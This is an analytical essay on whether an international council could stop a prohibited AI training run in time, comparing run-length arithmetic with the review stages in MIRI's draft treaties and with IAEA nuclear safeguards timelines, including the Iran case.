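# Sanctions that arrive after a prohibited AI training run is finished

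## What an international agreement on AI training would contain, and what exists today

An international agreement on AI training would be a treaty limiting how much computation anyone may use to build a single AI model. Such treaties have been proposed, but none is in force. Any such limit needs a body that decides when someone has broken it, and deciding takes time. Suppose a data centre in a member state begins a prohibited training run. Some weeks later, analysts in another member state notice how much electricity the building is using, and their government complains. The council that oversees the agreement asks the accused government for an explanation, argues over whether to send inspectors, sends them, reads their report and finally votes for economic sanctions. By then the run has ended and the developer has copied the finished model to computers elsewhere. The sanctions may hurt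 the state considerably, but the model still exists. How realistic this example is depends on how AI models are built and how the existing treaty drafts divide up enforcement.

### What the limit would apply to

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. A computer starts with random values, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The term also covers post-training, in which developers further train an existing model to improve its reasoning or its ability to follow instructions.

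A training run produces a file of learned parameters, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can use the model, and the file can be copied like any other. Developers also save the state of an unfinished run at intervals, so that a hardware failure does not erase all their progress. Training can resume from any of these saved states, called checkpoints, on the same machines or on others. An inspector who switches off the machines but leaves the checkpoints therefore only interrupts the run.

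The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For standard language models, a common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion fragments comes to about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. Developers train models on computing clusters, which are groups of specialised chips with connections fast enough for all of them to share one run. A cluster's size is usually measured against the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

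An agreement would limit the computation used in training, rather than a model's abilities, because nobody can yet measure danger reliably. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that researchers generally regard testing models for dangerous abilities as an immature science. Changing the wording of a test can shift the result considerably, and no tester can foresee every way a model might do harm. A model also has to exist before it can be tested, so testing comes too late to decide whether training should start. A developer or an inspector can estimate computation before the run begins, from the number of chips and the time they will work. Computation is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, a regularity that researchers call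 scaling laws. And it requires hardware that is hard to hide and comes from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

Computation is an imperfect proxy for a model's ability. Scaling laws are observations about past models, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the threshold annually and another to review it every couple of months. The thresholds in their review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models whose developers have extra duties, but it does not prohibit training above that level.

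### Who declares, inspects and decides

The most detailed texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Its staff believe that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. The timing problem would arise under a limit on training even if states had adopted it for another reason.

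MIRI has produced two drafts of an international agreement. The first, called the book draft below, is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which was published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, called the report draft, is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues want an international agreement because a halt in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

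The report draft would prohibit every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists a tighter ceiling for post-training, 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the ceiling, and MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A violator could therefore exceed the ceiling using engineering that several companies have already mastered.

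Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would report the code, the data and the expected FLOP to the technical body, which is the agreement's permanent expert staff. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. Every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be kept in a facility that the technical body supervises. The staff would check that the chips there are not used for forbidden training, and the facility would have to close if they could not establish this. During an approved run, they could ask for data at particular checkpoints and pause the run if the results alarmed them.

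For undeclared clusters, the draft relies on national intelligence services, records of chip sales, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, a procedure taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, neutral inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice at another party's request. The council, the body of member states that governs the agreement, must approve the visit. When one party accuses another, the council may also arbitrate after the accused has had a few days to reply, and it decides whether a violation has taken place. It can then demand extra monitoring, restrict the violator's AI activities, require it to give up chips or call for sanctions. Governments would have to carry out the sanctions because the council cannot enforce them itself. The draft also gives governments some freedom to act without the council.

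The technical body has its strongest powers over developers who declare their training runs. It can stop a declared run immediately, but it has no such control over an undeclared run in an unmonitored building. Before an undeclared run can be penalized, the council must act at least twice, once for the inspection and once for the finding. The terms for leaving the agreement would also give a government in a hurry good reason to stay in and hide its run. A state must give twelve months' notice, and during that time the council and the technical body may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

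### A council of fifteen or a council of two

The two drafts differ most over who sits on the council and how it votes. The draft in If Anyone Builds It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties that meets at least once a year, a 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each hold a seat on the Executive Council. The conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across world regions.

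Each member has one vote, and the five permanent members do not have the veto they hold in the Security Council, so an accused state can be outvoted. On matters of substance, the council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of those present and voting. A challenge inspection also needs a majority. The quorum is two-thirds of the council, or ten members, so six votes can be enough when only ten members attend, and eight votes are always enough.

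In the report draft, the council at first includes only the United States and China. Others may join later, but MIRI allows that the membership might stay at two. The council acts only by unanimous consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent to a change.

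This seems right for a violation in a third country, because two governments that both want the run stopped can settle the matter in one conversation. When the suspect is American or Chinese, the same rule lets the accused country veto both the inspection and the finding, and MIRI's summary contains no provision for suspending an accused member's vote. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so the council would be weakest in the cases that matter most. The draft partly compensates by committing both countries to run their own verification with their own intelligence services, so each could learn of a violation even though it would still need the other's agreement for a joint decision. The book draft avoids the deadlock but requires persuading up to eight governments, some of which may depend on the accused for trade or protection. Neither draft has been tried,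 so what can be said about their speed comes from reading their rules.

Other proposals give the power to stop a run to different bodies. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, which would allow training above a threshold if the developer passes audits of the model, its information security and the company's internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee this and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Technical agencies would therefore make a decision that the draft in MIRI's report leaves largely to two governments. MIRI also wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, whereas the conditional treaty would let development continue wherever the auditors are satisfied. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on security policy, outlines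 a jointly governed technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. The article also considers whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on the size of a training run, and no council that could enforce one. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. Governments have since discussed the subject far more, but have focused mostly on testing and sharing information.

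The broadest initiative is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new international body, which might write standards, help with verification and convene governments whenever an AI system passed a certain level of ability. The call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no threshold. A capability threshold would also trigger action late, because testers can establish a capability only after training has produced at least a checkpoint of the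 model.

The American, Chinese, British and French leaders were not among the 22, so both members of the council in MIRI's report draft were missing, as were four of the five states with permanent seats in the book draft. By 30 October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). In the same weeks, Türkiye suggested a UN convention on AI and Singapore suggested a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. The United Nations has so far set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

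Two days after the launch, the United States opposed a global regulatory body at a Security Council meeting on AI. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology, urged governments to build up their own expertise and institutions and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and the French foreign minister asked for an international framework. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, supported international safety standards.

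Washington and Beijing now have a bilateral channel on AI. After Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a direct line for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the programme in similarly modest terms on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on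 AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on exchanging best practices for testing models before release, and on the incident line.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The understanding covers the use of AI but not its training. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and quotes Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

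Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that the two governments misjudge their own interests, and that mutual restraint in frontier development is the rational choice for each. The sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), discusses how to govern that development. Even if they are right about the incentives, an agreement would need a procedure for responding when one side breaks it, and that procedure would have to take less time than a training run.

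## How long a prohibited run takes and when a response is too late

A response can prevent a prohibited model only if it arrives before the violator has finished training. Written as an inequality, this timeliness condition is:

detection delay + review time + implementation time < completion time

The three terms on the left add up to the enforcement lag, and both sides count from the start of the prohibited run. The detection delay ends when the technical body or another government has evidence good enough to support a complaint. Review time runs from the complaint to the council's decision and includes the accused government's reply, any challenge inspection and the vote. Implementation time runs from the decision until the measure works. An order to stop training has worked once the machines are off and the violator no longer has the checkpoints. Governments can announce sanctions in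 a day, but the run continues until the accused government gives in, so implementation time includes that wait.

Completion time runs from the start of the prohibited run until the violator has weights it can use. The starting point depends on the kind of violation. Under MIRI's report draft, an unapproved run above 10^22 FLOP breaks the agreement from the start. If inspectors approved a smaller run and the developer continues past the approved amount, the prohibited run starts at that point. In either case the violator has to gather chips, data and engineers first, and other governments may notice these preparations before the prohibited run starts.

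In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a similar inequality to model two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. The detection delay plus the implementation delay must be shorter than the time a secret violator needs to catch up with the leading country. The model has no separate term for review because the leading country responds by resuming its own development, which it can do without asking a council. The deadline is also different, since catching up takes a whole research programme and perhaps several training runs.

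In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks as the pause goes on. The two countries keep buying chips, so a violator who starts later has more computation and catches up sooner. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. If the parties agreed at the beginning to a standard of detection within a year, they could meet it by detecting a violation after ten months, but that would be too late for a violation that began a year into the pause. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates, and they depend on computing capacity doubling every six months. A cap on chip production would slow the decline in catch-up time.

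### The arithmetic of a training run

The completion time of a single run follows from a short formula:

completion time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use in training. Utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a real run achieves, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Assuming 40%, which is reasonable for a large cluster, one H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 1,000 deliver about 4 × 10^17. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the report draft, then takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, on 1,000 chips and 2.9 days on 10,000.

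A model at the frontier needs far more computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, a run of this size would take about 146 days. The same formula gives the other combinations:

| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP (ceiling in the report draft) | 10^25 FLOP (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
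|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 146 days |

The figures are approximate. The 29 days in the second row become 39 at 30% utilisation and 23 at 50%. Ten times as many chips usually shorten a run by somewhat less than a factor of ten, because a bigger cluster loses more time to coordination and breakdowns. Newer chips are faster than the H100. None of this changes the orders of magnitude. The first row helps to explain why the report draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unsupervised, since a cluster of 16 would need five years to reach the ceiling.

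The table also shows how much the timing problem depends on which limit the violator crosses. A large cluster passes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within days, and one with 100,000 chips does so in seven hours. Nobody could notice the violation, complain and obtain a decision in seven hours, so only someone already on site with the authority to stop the machines could prevent it. A frontier run on the same 100,000 chips takes almost five months, which at least leaves time for a complaint and a decision.

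Published data on run lengths support the five-month estimate. Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at the time, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also estimated that runs longer than 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14, make no economic sense, because a developer could instead start later and do a shorter run with better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between 2025 and 2029. Counting back from May 2027 at the same growth rate gives about four and a half months for the middle of 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. This is close to the 146 days from the formula, although xAI may not have used 100,000 H100s and the trend is uncertain.

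The economic limit on run length applies to companies competing in a market, whereas a violator would want to finish before anyone noticed, which favours more chips and a shorter run. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run. An inspector who estimates the finishing date from the size of the cluster on the day of discovery may therefore expect the run to finish later than it will.

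Clusters are also getting faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the length of runs grows 1.4 times a year, computation per second must grow about 3.6 times a year. The largest clusters would then cross a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP about 3.6 times faster each year, and the seven hours in the table would fall to about two after one year.

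### Crossing the limit is different from building a dangerous model

A run that passes 10^24 FLOP violates the report's draft agreement, but the resulting model may be harmless. Scher and colleagues write that they chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both only slightly above the ceiling, with gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in 12 days. But the developers of both models have published the weights, so a violator would gain very little by repeating their work. A government that risks sanctions by breaking a treaty would presumably want to train a larger model.

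There are thus two deadlines: when the run passes the legal ceiling, and when the violator has a model that can do serious damage. If the council misses only the first, its response can still prevent the harm. Suppose models became that dangerous at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would cross the ceiling on the first day and reach the dangerous level almost five months later, and a response at any time in between would be worthwhile. A lower ceiling lets inspectors call a run a violation earlier, which leaves more time to stop it. This is a reason to set the ceiling low regardless of how dangerous models at the ceiling are.

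The second deadline is unknown, and it is coming closer. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about three each year, with a range of two to six. At that rate, a model that takes 146 days to train on 100,000 chips today would take 49 days a year from now and 16 days in two years. A smaller cluster of 10,000 chips would need four years to train it today, but only a little over five months in two years. The report draft restricts research on algorithms partly to prevent this. It is hard to say how well such a restriction would work, since research on algorithms is much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

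### Checkpoints, copies and second clusters

Training has no natural end, which makes completion time harder to use. Post-training can go through several rounds, and developers may later train the same weights further. Each stage produces a working model. The report draft sets a separate ceiling for post-training, where the relevant amounts of compute are also smaller. A cluster of 10,000 chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours.

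Checkpoints have value before the first stage is over. After 28 hours, the run in the 146-day example has used as much computation as DeepSeek-R1's training did. After ten days it has used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 30 times the ceiling. The checkpoint from the tenth day would be worse than a model designed for that amount of computation, because a very large model is still undertrained at that point. Still, a model's predictions usually improve fastest at the beginning of a run. If an order stopped the run on day 100 but let the developer keep the checkpoints, the developer would have a model trained with about two-thirds of the planned computation. With some post-training, that model might be good enough for the developer's purpose.

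The violator can therefore decide, within limits, when to end its run. If it fears discovery, it can stop early and accept a weaker model. The council should compare the enforcement lag with the time to the first checkpoint that would do real damage. That checkpoint may come well before the planned end of the run.

Once the weights exist, copying them takes hours at most on a good connection. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, or one terabyte if they use one byte per parameter and accept a small loss of quality. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre, transfers two terabytes in about 27 minutes. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about four and a half hours. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger because it also contains a more precise copy of the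 parameters and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them. In a common set-up, the checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for the same model, and copying it takes about three hours at 10 gigabits per second.

Running a copy also takes much less hardware than the original training run. The weights of this model would fit into the memory of 25 H100s, while training it might have occupied 100,000. Once the run is finished, an order to stop has to reach every copy rather than one very large cluster.

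An unfinished run is harder to move than a finished model. The checkpoint is as easy to move as the weights, but continuing the run requires a second cluster with enough chips, fast connections between them and enough electricity. If the developer were halfway through the 146-day run and could continue only on 10,000 chips, the second half would take two years. The shortage of large clusters thus gives the authorities some protection, provided they know where the other large clusters are and who is using them. That protection would weaken if developers became good at spreading one run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances of this kind to let many data centres work as one.

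### How soon anyone would notice

At a declared site, inspectors already know the building and the number of chips, but they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and sorts their measures by purpose. Some measures monitor the chips at work, such as on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors on the power supply and network. These could reveal a prohibited run within hours if inspectors can distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could do so from power consumption alone when the operator is a well-resourced state, though temporary access to the code would help.

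Other measures check a developer's declarations afterwards. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre records everything its chips have done. Inspectors verify samples of the record, for instance by rerunning part of the declared work in a facility both sides trust. The data centre must then show that the hours it cannot account for are too few to have allowed a violation.

Periodic audits are too slow to enforce a low compute ceiling at a large site, but they could catch an attempt to build a frontier model there. A prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million such hours in a month, so its accounts would have to be accurate to within about 1% to reveal the run. At a site with 10,000 chips, the run would take up about 10% of the month's hours. Even perfect monthly accounts would reveal the violation only after it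 had happened, because the larger site could finish the run in seven hours. A frontier run would occupy that entire site for months, and the first monthly audit would uncover it about 116 days before it finished.

Implementation can also be fast at a declared site because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. They consider a shutdown reliable even where subtler measures leave doubts. Many of those measures still have to be developed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

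The literature on undeclared sites deals mostly with whether anyone would find them, and much less with how soon. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, satellite detection may fail, and 1,000 chips can cross the report draft's ceiling in 29 days. A frontier run leaves more time for detection, because a site at the limit of reliable detection would need four years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

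Koopmanschap and Barten also cite work by Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the others belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Intelligence services would presumably find more than a research institute using public sources. But even a few per cent of the unexplained chips would be enough for several clusters of 10,000.

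For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* suggests also using records from the suppliers of a data centre's many other specialised components, and combining them with news reports, social media posts and inspections of suspect sites. These methods could reduce the detection delay to zero or less, because a large data centre takes a long time to build and a government that learns of it during construction can ask questions before any training begins. However, outsiders would still need access or an informant to know when a prohibited run starts inside the building.

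At the other extreme, governments might learn of the run only when the developer releases the model. That is always too late to stop the run, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. A violator also has little reason to announce the model at all.

Detection at an undeclared site depends partly on luck, so the average delay has to be well below the time available. Gan treats discovery as a random event that is equally likely at any moment. For a 90% chance of discovering a run within a certain period, the authorities' average time to discovery then has to be no more than 43% of that period. To have that chance of discovering the 146-day run before it ended, they would need an average of 63 days. If review and implementation together took 60 days, the average would have to fall to 37 days. For the 29-day run on 1,000 chips,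 it would have to be 13 days, even if review and implementation took no time. Evidence probably accumulates as a run goes on, which would make long runs somewhat easier to catch than Gan's assumption implies.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons, and they have to find out before the state has a bomb. The agency starts from what it calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one nuclear device. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the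 metal parts of a weapon, and sets a goal for detection accordingly. The 2001 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
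| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors use the goals to decide how often to visit a facility. The IAEA glossary allows longer intervals in states where the agency has concluded there are no undeclared nuclear activities. The 2022 edition has the same conversion times and still bases the requirements for timely detection on them, although the agency now plans its inspections separately for each state. The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium also remains current. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly verification.

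The IAEA's conversion times rest on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the process with substitute materials and has finished all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that the violator has its data, code and engineers ready and only the computation remains. Conversion time then corresponds to completion time, and inspectors could set their inspection intervals by cluster size, as the IAEA does by type of material. To catch a violator before it reached 10^24 FLOP, they would have to check a cluster of 1,000 H100s at least monthly, check one of 10,000 every two or three days, and monitor one of 100,000 continuously.

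However, the IAEA ties its intervals to the significant quantity, the amount of material needed for a weapon, and AI has no equivalent. The report draft's ceiling is a cautious guess at where to start worrying. The figures for conversion times were also the same in 2001 and 2022, while the time needed to complete a training run falls every year as chips and algorithms improve, so an AI agreement would need to revise its intervals regularly.

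Regular inspections limit detection delay only if inspectors have access, as events in Iran show. Inspectors have not been able to return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Its last figure was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Inspectors should check this material every month, and the agency's director general has said it could be enough for ten bombs. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, which said the agency still had not inspected the plant and did not know exactly where it was. Seventeen months after the declaration, the delay in detecting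 any activity there was still growing. Declaring a data centre would likewise achieve little unless inspectors could enter it.

The goals have drawn criticism even for states that cooperate. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the IAEA's shortest conversion time, seven to ten days, against the history of the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium components in nine days or less, which makes the IAEA's figure plausible. If so, the detection goal of one month is too long, since a state could finish a weapon's parts weeks before inspectors came. Cochran added that inspections were less frequent than the goals require because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

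Cochran also thought a month was too short for the steps that follow detection, which the goal does not cover. Once inspectors have found something, the IAEA's staff must write a report for its Board of Governors, the board must report to the Security Council, and governments need time to put pressure on the state. He thought a month would not be enough even for the two reports.

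## Why review by an international council takes so long

Cochran's criticism of nuclear safeguards concerned the weeks after inspectors find something, when officials write reports and governments confer. In an AI agreement, these weeks make up the review and implementation terms of the timeliness condition. A complaint normally passes through seven stages: a request for clarification, the accused government's reply, an inspection, a technical finding, a political finding, the choice of a penalty, and its implementation by national governments. Each stage is hard to shorten because it protects something governments care about.

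### The stages and their deadlines

Before a government complains, it has to decide how much to reveal. Its evidence of a hidden cluster may come from satellites, intercepted messages or an informant, and showing it to the accused government would reveal how to hide better or whom to arrest. Officials therefore spend time removing details or looking for a second source they can show openly. They also have to convince other governments. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how many American allies came to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that governments often find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it. No treaty can set a deadline for this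 stage, because nobody else knows that it has begun.

Under Article XI of MIRI's report draft, the accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that even five may be too long for AI. The reply lets the accused answer and can make an inspection unnecessary, since a building that draws a lot of power may only be running finished models for customers. But it also gives a guilty government five days' warning, which is longer than a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs to reach the draft's ceiling on training compute. If the reply is late or evasive, the only consequence in the draft is that the complainant may take the matter to the council.

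A complainant in a hurry can skip this exchange, since Article X lets any party ask the council directly for a challenge inspection. Similarly, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may request a special session of all the parties if its doubts persist after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, and it can request an inspection at any point.

The report draft sets no deadline for the council to approve an inspection. The council can also respond to a request by asking for more information, as many times as it likes. Since approval takes consensus, an accused member can block it. Article X of the book draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead lets a majority of its council approve an inspection as soon as a 24-hour search for consensus ends.

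Once the council has called for an inspection, both drafts give the host state 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other parties may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave. This would prevent the violator from driving away with the chips, but not from sending a checkpoint to another building over a network within hours. Both the accused and the complaining government must have approved the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, so this requirement causes no delay if the parties have agreed on the lists beforehand. To protect military and commercial secrets, the drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory and allow inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

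The inspectors then have to find out what the chips have been doing, which can be harder than getting into the building. The operator may have erased its records or may claim that the run stopped below the ceiling. Neither draft limits the time for this work. In the report draft, the council can ask the technical body for further documents and closed technical sessions, which make a false accusation less likely but delay the result.

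After the technical finding, the council decides whether the facts amount to a violation. Members who agree that a run passed the ceiling may still disagree over whether the government knew or whether the excess was an accident. Then they choose a response. The council in the report draft can call for sanctions and other measures, and it can also recommend Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes by individual states. Bargaining over the response takes time because the council needs the consent of the governments that will carry it out. A government that never agreed to sanctions will probably enforce them badly.

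Even willing governments need time to rewrite export rules and find the assets they must freeze. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, it gave all states 60 days to report the steps they had taken (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006).

The deadlines in the report draft cover two of these stages and add up to six days. The last column of the table is an illustration of how long the process might take if everyone cooperated:

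| Stage | Deadline in the report draft | Optimistic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Accused government explains itself | 5 days | 5 days |
| Council approves an inspection | none | 2 days |
| Host state opens the site | 24 hours | 1 day |
| Inspectors investigate and report | none | 7 days |
| Council finds a violation | none | 7 days |
| Council chooses a measure | none | 3 days |
| Governments carry it out and the violator gives in | none | 14 days |
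| Total | | 39 days |

Even if another government complained the moment the run began, this response would come too late for the 2.9-day run on 10,000 chips and the 29-day run on 1,000 chips. Skipping the request for clarification reduces the total to 34 days, still too long for both. The 146-day frontier run leaves 107 days for detection. On Gan's assumption about discovery, the authorities would need to detect such runs in about 46 days on average to have a 90% chance of stopping one in time.

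Scher and colleagues call their timetable aggressive and hope it is fast enough that governments will wait for the council's ruling before resorting to Protective Actions. But they set no deadlines for the council's own decisions, only for the accused state to reply and open the site.

The draft has a quicker route for when a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes. Under Article IV, a party that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it, and does not need to wait for the council. The seven stages matter when a government is behind the prohibited run or protects the company responsible.

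### Iran, 2002 to 2006

No AI case exists, but the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme went through the same stages, and its documents are public. On 15 August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, according to USIP's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. In September, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an Iranian vice-president whether this was true. The vice-president gave some information and agreed to a visit to both sites, the IAEA (2003) reported. The two sides planned it for October, but IAEA officials did not arrive until 21 February 2003.

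The technical work was slow partly because the evidence was ambiguous. RFE/RL's *Iran* (2003) reported in August that the agency had found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from Natanz. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment, and the agency's later analysis largely supported this. A council that had treated the particles as proof that Iran was secretly enriching uranium to that level would probably have been wrong.

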